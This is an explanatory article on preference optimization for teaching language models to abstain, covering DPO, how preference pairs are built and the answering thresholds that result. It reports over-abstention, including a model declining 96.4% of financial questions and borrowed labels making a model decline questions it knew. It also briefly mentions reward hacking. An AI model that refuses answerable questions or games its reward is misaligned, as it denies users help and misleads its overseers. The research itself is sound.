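# Preference optimization that ranks "I don't know" above wrong answers

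## What does it mean to rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. One remedy is to teach a model to say "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong. Developers can do this by taking two responses to the same question and training the model to favour the better one. A correct answer ranks above "I don't know", which ranks above a wrong answer. Training on such comparisons is called preference optimization. Developers mostly use it to make models more helpful or less harmful, but in 2024 researchers began to use it to teach this ranking too.

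The technical term for saying "I don't know" is abstention. It covers any response that gives no answer because the model lacks the knowledge or evidence. A safety refusal is different because the model may well have the answer, but its developer has trained it not to give it.

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about which dwarf is a main character in *The Lord of the Rings*. "Gimli" is correct, and "I'm not able to answer that" is an abstention. "Thorin Oakenshield" is wrong, but a reader could easily miss the error because Thorin is a dwarf from *The Hobbit*, by the same author. Language models generate words partly at random, so one model can give different answers to the same question. In the example, three of ten tries are right and seven are wrong.

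### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Some wrong answers come from pretraining, in which a model fits the statistics of a huge body of text. Birthdays don't follow patterns the way spelling does, so a model has difficulty learning a birthday that appears only once in the text and can easily make one up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong when a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once, even if the text contains no errors.

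Later training could replace many of those errors with abstentions, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 30% chance of naming the right dwarf earns 0.3 points on average, while an abstention earns zero, so guessing is the better strategy. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the OpenAI post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Across 1,000 such questions, a model that guesses would get about three right and 997 wrong, and would still outscore a model that always abstained. Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever a test-taker believes about the answers, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, because at least one response has a positive chance of being right and an abstention has none.

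Their review of ten influential benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. O4-mini scored higher on accuracy, the usual measure, despite making more than three times as many errors. The researchers then told both models in the prompt that abstaining would earn nothing. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, while its errors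 rose to 76.7%. So its lower accuracy in the first test reflected how often it guessed, and is weak evidence of how much it knew.

Penalizing wrong answers means that guessing no longer always beats abstaining. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing on the dwarf question has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so abstaining, which scores zero, is better. Any positive penalty ranks a correct answer first, abstaining second and a wrong answer last. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, uses the same order but, as Kalai and colleagues point out, attaches no numbers. The order alone doesn't determine how much worse an error is than an abstention, or therefore how sure a model should be before it answers.

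### Coverage, accuracy and answered accuracy

With three outcomes, one number can no longer describe a model's performance. Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers, rightly or wrongly. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it answers correctly. Answered accuracy, which some papers call precision or selective accuracy, is the share of the model's answers that are correct. The table gives all three measures for three invented models on the same 100 questions.

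| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Accuracy | Answered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| After training | 45 | 15 | 40 | 60% | 45% | 75% |
| Extremely cautious | 2 | 0 | 98 | 2% | 2% | 100% |

Accuracy always equals coverage times answered accuracy, so in the middle row it is 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. If 35 of that model's 40 abstentions replaced wrong answers and 5 replaced right ones, the 5 are over-abstentions, and the model lost 5 right answers to avoid 35 errors. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. If a paper reports only answered accuracy, readers can't see how many right answers were lost, and the model in the bottom row gets a perfect score.

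Some strong models of late 2026 come close to the bottom row when a prompt lets them abstain. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave five models 1,800 four-option questions about financial facts from January to September 2026, first with a forced choice and then with "I don't know" as an extra option. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra got 53.8% right when it had to choose. When it could abstain, it did so 96.4% of the time and its accuracy fell to 3.5%, although 98.4% of the answers it gave were correct. Blind guessing would get 25%, so the forced score includes some lucky guesses, but a rough correction for guessing still leaves about 38%. The other four models abstained on between 64% and 87% of the questions, and between 52% and 76% of the answers they gave were correct. It is hard to judge everyday caution from this test, because many of the facts fall near or after the models' knowledge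 cutoffs and the models ran at their lowest reasoning settings. Other tests have found models answering too often. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with prompts that stated the credit for abstaining. When the terms amounted to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained on everything. Newer models don't always abstain more, either. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory, with more right answers, more wrong ones and a slightly lower net score.

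### From target answers to preference pairs

The simplest way to teach abstention is supervised fine-tuning, which gives a model one target response for each prompt. A model with parameters (adjustable numbers) $\theta$ produces response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. A response is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Fine-tuning makes the target responses more likely by adjusting $\theta$ to lower the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the prompts and targets in the training set.

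*Alignment for Honesty* applied this to Llama-2-Chat, Meta's openly available chat models, with 8,000 trivia questions. Telling a model in the prompt that it may decline had not been enough, so Yang and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and counted the question as known if a large enough share were correct. The training target was one of the model's own correct responses for a known question and a fixed apology for any other. Another version kept every sample, so the dwarf question would appear in the training set ten times, three with "Gimli" and seven with the apology.

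They also measured the tradeoff between losing correct answers and avoiding wrong ones. Their over-conservativeness score is the share of formerly correct questions on which the model now abstains. For the trained model in the table, this is 5 out of 50, or 10%. Their prudence score is the share of abstentions among questions that the model did not get right before and does not get right now. For the same model, this is 35 out of 50, or 70%.

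Fine-tuning of this kind has no way to mark a response as bad. "Thorin Oakenshield" never appears in the training set, so nothing directly lowers its probability, and an apology counts as just as good a target as a correct answer. A preference pair shows which of two responses is better. It consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for "winning" and "losing"). For the dwarf question, one pair could rank "Gimli" above the abstention, and another could rank the abstention above "Thorin Oakenshield".

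Two papers from early 2024 built pairs like these. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) ranked correct answers above abstentions when the model knew the answer, and abstentions above wrong answers when it did not. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback, which inserts abstentions into automatically generated comparisons and trains a reward model on them.

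### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward-model loss

A pair records which response won, and training needs a number to adjust. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every response a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of winning depend on the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

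Here $y_w \succ y_l$ means that $y_w$ beats $y_l$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If "Gimli" has a score of 2, the abstention 0 and "Thorin Oakenshield" −1, then "Gimli" beats the abstention with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, and the abstention beats "Thorin Oakenshield" with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to all three would not change these probabilities. The 0.73 is the probability that the abstention wins the comparison, not an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong about the dwarf.

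A reward model is a network that learns such scores from pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the common recipe: start from the fine-tuned language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

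where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. If the abstention scores one point above the wrong answer, that pair contributes a loss of about 0.31. If it scores one point below, the loss is about 1.31. The loss keeps shrinking as the gap widens, so a pair on its own teaches the order and sets no particular distance between the two responses.

The finished reward model can pick the best of several sampled responses, or it can guide further training by reinforcement learning, in which the language model produces responses and shifts towards those that score well. The usual objective is

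$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first average is over prompts from the training set and responses the model produces. The second term penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from which this stage began. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures this drift as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own responses, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. Without the penalty, the model could shift toward responses on which the reward model's scores are no longer accurate.

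### The DPO loss

This pipeline takes a lot of computing and can be unstable. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists the pipeline's known problems, which include reward hacking, where the language model's scores rise without its answers improving, and the computing needed for a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop.

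The derivation starts from a known fact about the objective above. For any reward $r$, the best possible model has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round to give the reward in terms of the model:

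$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term is identical in both, so it cancels. With the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, what remains is a score $s_\theta$ that needs only the probabilities of the two models:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

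The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with this score put in, averaged over the same set of pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$ A response earns a high score if training has made it more likely than it was under the reference model. Lowering the loss raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the model currently orders wrongly get more weight.

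Suppose the reference model gives the abstention a probability of 0.01 and "Thorin Oakenshield" 0.40, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. Before the first update, the trained model is identical to the reference model, so both implied scores are zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, whatever the two probabilities are. If training then raises the abstention to 0.10 and lowers the wrong answer to 0.20, the loss falls to about 0.55 and the abstention has the higher implied score, but the wrong answer is still twice as likely as the abstention.

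## How are the preference pairs built from a model's own answers?

Neither the DPO loss nor the reward-model loss includes a check for bad pairs, so the results depend heavily on which responses go into the pairs. In much preference training, people read two responses and pick the better one. That works poorly here because a person can check that "Gimli" is correct but can't tell whether this model gets the question right reliably or by luck. Developers therefore build the pairs automatically from the model's own answers.

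The developer starts with questions that have reference answers, such as those in TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. As Yang and colleagues did for fine-tuning, the developer samples several of the model's answers to each question and labels the question as known, unknown or (in some recipes) mixed, based on the share of correct answers. The label determines which two kinds of response to pair, and the developer picks one of each. The abstention usually has to come from outside the samples, because chat models of 2023 and 2024 seldom abstained unprompted. When Cheng and colleagues searched Llama-2-7b-chat's answers for phrases such as "I don't know" and "not sure", they found very few.

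### Three recipes

Cheng and colleagues drew ten answers from that model for each of TriviaQA's 87,622 training questions. They counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. Only 45% of their test questions meet this strict labelling threshold of 1.0.

They then split the labelled training questions in half. They used one half for a warm-up round of fine-tuning, with the same kinds of target as in *Alignment for Honesty*, and the other half to build the preference pairs. For each question in the second half, they sampled new responses from the warmed-up model and, depending on the question's label, ranked either a correct response above the abstention or the abstention above a wrong response. If they had built pairs from the warm-up half, the model would often have repeated the targets it had just learned.

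*Rejection Improves Reliability* adds a comparison between correct and wrong answers. If $N_c$ of $N$ samples are correct, the rule is

$$\text{pair} = \begin{cases} \text{correct} \succ \text{abstention} & \text{if } N_c = N \\ \text{correct} \succ \text{wrong} & \text{if } 1 \le N_c < N \\ \text{abstention} \succ \text{wrong} & \text{if } N_c = 0 \end{cases}$$

with each response picked at random from those of its kind. The paper applies this rule to 10,000 arithmetic questions, which a calculator can grade.

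*Drawing the Line* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies a method called InBoL to LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. A question counts as known if at least 80% of the model's sampled answers are correct, and as unknown if at most 20% are. Known and unknown questions get the same pairs as in Cheng and colleagues' recipe. A mixed question, which falls between the two cut-offs, gets one pair that ranks a correct answer above a wrong one and another that ranks an abstention above a wrong answer. InBoL's loss weights these two pairs by the share of correct samples. The model first went through a warm-up on 11,000 examples, about a quarter of them abstentions, and then trained on about 24,000 pairs.

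Suppose a model answers question A correctly in ten of ten samples, question B in six and question C in none. The table shows which pairs each recipe would build.

| Recipe | A (10 of 10) | B (6 of 10) | C (0 of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | correct ≻ abstention | abstention ≻ wrong | abstention ≻ wrong |
| *Rejection Improves Reliability* | correct ≻ abstention | correct ≻ wrong | abstention ≻ wrong |
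| Wang and colleagues | correct ≻ abstention | correct ≻ wrong; abstention ≻ wrong | abstention ≻ wrong |

The recipes differ only in how they treat B. Cheng and colleagues treat it exactly like C, so its pairs favour abstaining and never include the model's correct answers. The rule in *Rejection Improves Reliability* trains the model to prefer its correct answer to its wrong one and doesn't use abstention for B. Wang and colleagues use two pairs, which rank both the correct answer and the abstention above the wrong answer but don't rank those two against each other.

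Only B questions have both correct and wrong answers, so only they could provide pairs for the full ranking of correct answer, then abstention, then wrong answer. But none of the recipes ranks a correct answer above an abstention on B, so the model has to learn the full ranking from pairs on different questions.

The methods also differ on questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If the model gets nine of ten answers right, Cheng and colleagues train it to prefer abstaining to its one wrong answer, while Wang and colleagues train it to prefer answering to abstaining. If it gets one of ten right, *Rejection Improves Reliability* ranks that answer above the nine wrong ones, even though it may have been a lucky guess.

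Ten samples also give a noisy result. A model with a 90% chance of being right on each try will get all ten right only about 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. The strict threshold would therefore label the question unknown about two times in three, and a second round of sampling could easily reverse the label. More samples give a better estimate of the model's chance of being right. TruthRL, a 2025 training method, takes 256 per question.

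### Does the choice on mixed questions matter?

Wang and colleagues tested this by training LLaVA-1.5 with the ordinary DPO loss and changing only the pairs for mixed questions. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's averages across four image benchmarks not used in training. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of correct answers and abstentions.

| Pairs for mixed questions | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
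|---|---|---|---|
| abstention ≻ wrong | 50.3% | 29.5% | 20.2% |
| correct ≻ wrong | 55.1% | 18.6% | 26.3% |
| both | 52.9% | 20.4% | 26.8% |

Switching from the abstention pair to the correct-answer pair raised accuracy by about five percentage points and errors by about six. In the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy also rose, from 52.7% to 56.4%, and errors rose from 23.2% to 27.2%. So a developer who decides how to handle questions like B is also choosing how often the model will answer, though this choice isn't explicit in the training objective.

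Using both pairs did not reliably combine the advantages of each. On the smaller model, it gave lower accuracy and slightly more errors than the correct-answer pair alone. On the larger model, its results fell between those of each pair alone on all three measures. The differences are only a few points, and each setting has a single reported figure, so the direction of the main shift is better supported than its exact size.

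### Labels without reference answers

When a question has no reference answer, *Rejection Improves Reliability* uses agreement among the samples as a stand-in for correctness. It counts how many samples give the most common answer, $N_s$, and compares that with half the number of samples, rounded up. If $N_s$ is higher, the preference pair ranks an answer above the abstention, and if it is lower, the order is reversed. With ten samples, the model learns to answer when six or more match and to abstain when four or fewer do. The rule as written gives no pair when exactly five match.

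The paper used this method on 2,000 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, without looking at the solutions. A reward model already trained on general helpfulness ranked 51.6% of the GSM8K test pairs correctly. Adding the agreement-based pairs raised that only to 53.4%, where chance is 50%. The paper attributes this weak result to noise in the agreement labels. Adding arithmetic pairs graded by calculator as well raised accuracy to 67.1%.

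The dwarf question shows one way that noise gets into the preference pairs. The model answered "Gimli" three times in ten. If its seven wrong answers were all "Thorin Oakenshield", that answer would get seven votes, and the rule would count the question as one the model can answer. The rule then picks one of the ten answers at random to rank above the abstention, so there would be a 70% chance that the training data ranks "Thorin Oakenshield" above "I don't know". Always picking the most common answer would be worse here, because that answer is wrong.

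Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, which they call a self-consistent error. They took the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples, and counted an error as self-consistent only if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Checking whether samples agree will therefore catch a smaller share of a stronger model's errors.

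They also tested semantic entropy, a more refined measure of agreement that groups the samples by meaning and calculates how spread out they are across the groups. Some abstention training already uses it to separate known from unknown questions. On errors that varied between samples, it gave a wrong answer a higher error score than a right one 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. On self-consistent errors, it did so only 36% to 54% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. This failure is partly built into the test, because the samples agree on self-consistent errors by definition. It still matters for pair building, because a pair built from any such question would train the model to prefer a false answer to an abstention.

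With reference answers, a question that gets ten identical wrong answers is labeled correctly, in the same way as question C, but this doesn't guarantee that the model can learn from the label. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect errors from a model's internal activations. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the probe rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 92% of the time when the model's wrong answers varied, and 79% of the time when it kept giving the same wrong answer. The model's activations seem to contain less information that it could use to learn to abstain on questions where it repeats the same error.

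A second model may help when no reference answers exist. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a probe on another model's activations raised the 79% figure to 87%. Tan and colleagues used the second model to detect errors, not to build preference pairs, but a developer could drop any agreement-based pair on which two different models disagree.

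### What grading errors do to a pair

Even with a reference answer, a program has to decide whether a response matches it. Cheng and colleagues checked whether the response contained the reference text. They relied on earlier work that found this method agreed with human graders about 90% of the time on a sample of TriviaQA and more than 80% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

A strict labelling threshold magnifies these errors. Suppose a model always answers a question correctly, but the grader independently marks one right answer in twenty as wrong. If all ten samples must pass, the question is labelled unknown 40% of the time. The recipe then ranks the abstention above a response marked wrong, but the only such responses are right answers that the grader misread, so the pair trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to a correct answer.

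An occasional grading error affects the other recipes less. Under the rule in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, one misgraded sample turns question A into a mixed question and pairs two right answers against each other, which teaches the model little beyond wording. InBoL's cut-off of 0.8 allows a mistake or two before the label changes. But grading errors often repeat. If the model always phrases the right answer in a way that the grader marks wrong, all ten samples fail and every recipe trains the model to abstain.

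Wang and colleagues had this problem with image questions and added a second step, in which Llama 2 13B rechecks the responses that string matching has marked wrong. They compared both methods with human grades on 200 responses. String matching alone reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.749, and the two-step grader reached 0.885. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement. Some of the second step's decisions are debatable. For example, it accepted one response by treating "England" and "the United Kingdom" as the same country, which strictly they aren't. It also can't catch a wrong answer that mentions the right one, because string matching has already marked that answer correct.

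Later work often leaves grading entirely to a language model. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to grade answers and compared its verdicts with those of Gemma 2 9B. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.956 on TriviaQA and 0.828 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The SciQ score was lower partly because some questions had several valid answers but only one in the reference. High agreement is reassuring, but it can't rule out mistakes that both models make. Grading also matters to developers who don't store preference pairs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models, describes reinforcement learning for instruction following with abstention in which a verifier scores each outcome, so the verifier's errors directly affect the reward.

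There is some evidence that DPO can tolerate bad correctness labels. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), Nemotron-8B trained on pairs of maths solutions written by a smaller model. The chosen and rejected solutions could each be right or wrong, which gave four training sets. All four raised the model's score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, including the set that ranked wrong solutions above right ones.

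That result probably doesn't carry over to abstention pairs. Two maths solutions are both attempts at an answer, and a model can learn useful habits from the chosen one even if its final number is wrong. When one response is an abstention, the main difference is whether the model answers at all, so reversing the pair teaches the model the opposite behaviour.

### One abstention sentence or many?

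Cheng and colleagues used the same sentence for every abstention, beginning "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". When the model has produced no abstention of its own, *Rejection Improves Reliability* draws one at random from 50 sentences written by ChatGPT. The ones printed in the paper are about arithmetic and mostly recommend a calculator. Wang and colleagues chose from about twenty sentences that all start with "Sorry". Some, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that", could just as well be safety refusals, so a user might not learn that the model lacks the information.

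A fixed sentence makes abstentions easy to count, because a program only has to search for it. But Cheng and colleagues found that training with the DPO loss alone sometimes left the model unable to generate the sentence accurately, so they added a small fine-tuning term that directly raises the probability of the chosen responses. At a labelling threshold of 1.0, the term raised the share of test questions that the model either answered correctly or rightly declined from 66.1% to 77.9%. At 0.5, where the model had no trouble generating the sentence, the term lowered the share from 74.3% to 72.4%.

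Some of the gain at the strict threshold may come from how abstentions were counted. The program recognized an abstention by its wording, so a model that declined in other words would appear to have given a wrong answer. This happened on ALCUNA, a set of questions about invented entities, where the DPO model sometimes rephrased the abstention sentence, so for that set the program searched for a shorter part of the sentence.

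Varied abstention sentences are closer to how people talk and don't tie the behaviour to one exact string, but they need a grader that recognizes abstentions by meaning. None of the three papers compares using a single abstention sentence with using varied ones.

The nearest evidence on wording comes from safety refusals. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two kinds of chosen response for unsafe requests: refusals written by people and refusals the model produced when a system prompt told it to refuse. The model gave the human-written refusals very low probability, and training towards them made it refuse too often and forget other skills. Training towards its own refusals had neither effect. An abstention sentence that the model would never produce unprompted could plausibly cause the same problems. The warm-up reduces that risk because the model already gives the sentence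 a reasonable probability when DPO starts.

### Why the labels must come from the same model

Each model needs its own labels, even though sharing one set would take less work, because one model may know the answer to a question that another doesn't. Labels from a weaker model teach a stronger one to abstain on things it knows, and labels from a stronger model teach a weaker one to answer when it can only guess. In both cases the labels don't match what the model knows, so the easiest thing for it to learn is which topics or phrasings tend to go with "I don't know". *Rejection Improves Reliability* makes a similar objection to public preference datasets, which often mix responses from several models.

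Cheng and colleagues tested labels based on other models' answers, though only with fine-tuning, not with preference pairs. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat three times, once each with labels based on its own answers, Mistral-7B-Instruct's and Baichuan2-7B-chat's. In the table, over-abstentions are abstentions on questions that Llama had answered correctly in all ten samples.

| Source of the labels | Correct | Wrong | Over-abstentions |
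|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 28.57% | 6.00% | 19.24% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.35% | 3.31% | 27.68% |
| Baichuan2-7B-chat | 8.85% | 1.71% | 36.37% |

With Baichuan's labels, the model's correct answers fell by almost twenty points, a drop of more than two thirds, while its errors fell by only about four points. The model declined more than a third of all questions despite knowing the answer.

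The test doesn't isolate the effect of borrowing labels, because the Mistral and Baichuan label sets also contained more "I don't know" targets, which alone makes a model more cautious. An and colleagues showed this by varying the share of known questions in a fine-tuning set of 20,000 examples. Correct answers and errors both rose with that share. Wang and colleagues found a similar sensitivity with preference pairs, and got their best balance with twice as many known questions as either unknown or mixed ones. A fair test of borrowed labels would keep the proportions equal and change only which questions carry which label. Cheng and colleagues didn't run that test, so their results show that careless borrowing hurts performance, but not how much of the harm comes from the mismatch in knowledge.

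### Removing questions near the boundary

Since the doubtful labels are mostly on questions like B, a developer could leave those questions out. An and colleagues tried this in April 2026 with a method called GeoDe. They argue that lucky guesses and formatting mistakes cause errors in labels based on right and wrong answers, and that these errors do the most damage where the model is unsure, a region they call the gray zone.

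GeoDe finds it with a probe. The researchers first had the model answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions and marked each answer right or wrong. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the mark from the model's final-layer activations at the last token of the question, before it had generated any answer. Such a probe draws a flat boundary through the space of activations, with questions it expects the model to get right on one side and the rest on the other. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector of activations and the probe has weights $\mathbf{w}$ and offset $b$, a question's distance from the boundary is

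$$d(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{|\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b|}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert}$$

They applied the probe to the remaining training questions and kept only the 25% farthest from the boundary. Questions on the "right" side kept their correct answer as the target, and those on the other side got "I don't know". They then ran ordinary fine-tuning on this smaller set.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with different selections of training questions. The score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of how well the model answers questions it previously got right and how well it abstains on questions it previously got wrong, so a model must do both to score well. The training questions came from TriviaQA, not Natural Questions.

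| Training questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest 25% from the boundary | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Middle 25% | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Nearest 25% | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| Only those with ten right or ten wrong samples | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| No filter | 75.0 | 58.7 |

In the top three rows, questions farther from the boundary made better training data, which fits the argument. For the questions nearest the boundary, the probe did little better than chance at telling known from unknown. But keeping only the farthest 6.25% of questions lowered the TriviaQA score to 68.1, which An and colleagues attribute to too little data.

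The fourth row drops B more simply, by keeping only questions whose ten sampled answers were all right or all wrong, and it came within 1.4 points of the probe on TriviaQA. An and colleagues also tried a version of GeoDe that reads the activations after the model has answered. It scored 75.6 on TriviaQA, below the simple filter, and tied with the filter at 60.0 on Natural Questions. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from dropping doubtful questions, however they are identified. The probe's practical advantage is that, once trained, it needs one pass over each question instead of ten sampled answers.

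Wang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They left mixed questions out of their fine-tuning data and tried cut-offs between 0.2 and 0.8. The widest gap between cut-offs, which discards the most questions, worked best.

Both results concern fine-tuning, which gives each question a single target, and no target is obviously right for B. GeoDe's tests also cover only models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Dropping B would lose more with preference pairs, because in both *Rejection Improves Reliability* and InBoL, mixed questions supply every pair that ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. Removing them would leave only comparisons between answering and abstaining.

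## What does the ranking commit a model to?

Mixed questions are hard to pair because a model could reasonably either answer them or abstain, and the ranking alone doesn't settle which is better. The right decision depends on how likely the answer is to be correct and on how much a correct answer, an abstention, and a wrong answer differ in value.

### The answering threshold

Suppose a correct answer scores $c$, an abstention $a$ and a wrong answer $w$, with $c > a > w$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected score of $pc + (1-p)w$, while abstaining always scores $a$. Answering is better when

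$$pc + (1-p)w > a$$

Subtracting $w$ from both sides gives $p(c-w) > a-w$. Since $c-w$ is positive, dividing by it gives

$$p > \frac{a-w}{c-w}$$

The fraction on the right is the answering threshold. With scores of +1, 0 and −1 it is $1/2$, and with scores of +1, 0 and −3 it is $3/4$. Both scales put the outcomes in the same order, but a model that gets question B right six times in ten should answer it under the first scale and abstain under the second. Answering B has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 = +0.2$ on the first scale and $0.6 - 1.2 = -0.6$ on the second.

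Any three scores in the right order give a threshold strictly between 0 and 1, and the choice of $a$ can put it anywhere in that range. The ranking therefore commits a model only to answering when it is certain to be right and abstaining when it is certain to be wrong. Answering only when 99% sure is consistent with the ranking, as is answering whenever there is a 1% chance of being right.

Different scales can give the same threshold, because adding a constant to all three scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, does not change the decision. To get a threshold of $t$, He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-t/(1-t)$ for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses $1-t$, 0 and $-t$ for the same outcomes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold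 Compliance*, follows Kalai and colleagues in using 1, $t$ and 0. At $t = 0.75$, an error scores $-3$ on the first scale and 0 on the third, but a model that maximizes its expected score behaves identically on all three. Moon traces the underlying rule to a 1970 paper by C. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input.

The threshold $t$ applies to each answer separately. As He and colleagues show, a model that follows it perfectly will have an accuracy of at least $t$ on the questions it answers, and often much more, because $p$ will be well above $t$ for many of them. Following the threshold requires a good estimate of $p$, which the scores don't supply. A model that is 80% confident but right only half the time would answer under the +1, 0, −3 scale and lose an average of one point per question.

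Models can have a confidence threshold for answering that the prompt doesn't state. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured the confidence of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model and adjusted it to match how often the model was right. Over 1,000 trials with no stated threshold, the model tended to abstain when this confidence was below about 67.5%, which corresponds to a penalty of roughly two points per error.

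Preference pairs contain no values for $c$, $a$ and $w$, so something else must determine the threshold. In DPO, the mix of pairs partly determines it, whether or not the developer intends this. Designers have also tried to control the threshold through the labels, the prompt and the weight of each pair.

### Setting caution through the labels

The labelling threshold is the simplest of these controls. Cheng and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, which allowed ten thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. For each threshold, they built a dataset and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on it. As they raised the threshold, more questions got the "I don't know" target, and the resulting models abstained more and gave fewer correct answers.

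As the threshold rose, the model correctly answered or rightly declined a larger share of questions, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that a high threshold makes a model more truthful. Part of that rise probably comes from the scoring, because an abstention counts as right on any question labelled unknown, and more questions get that label when the threshold is higher. If the threshold were so high that every question counted as unknown, a model that always abstained would score 100%.

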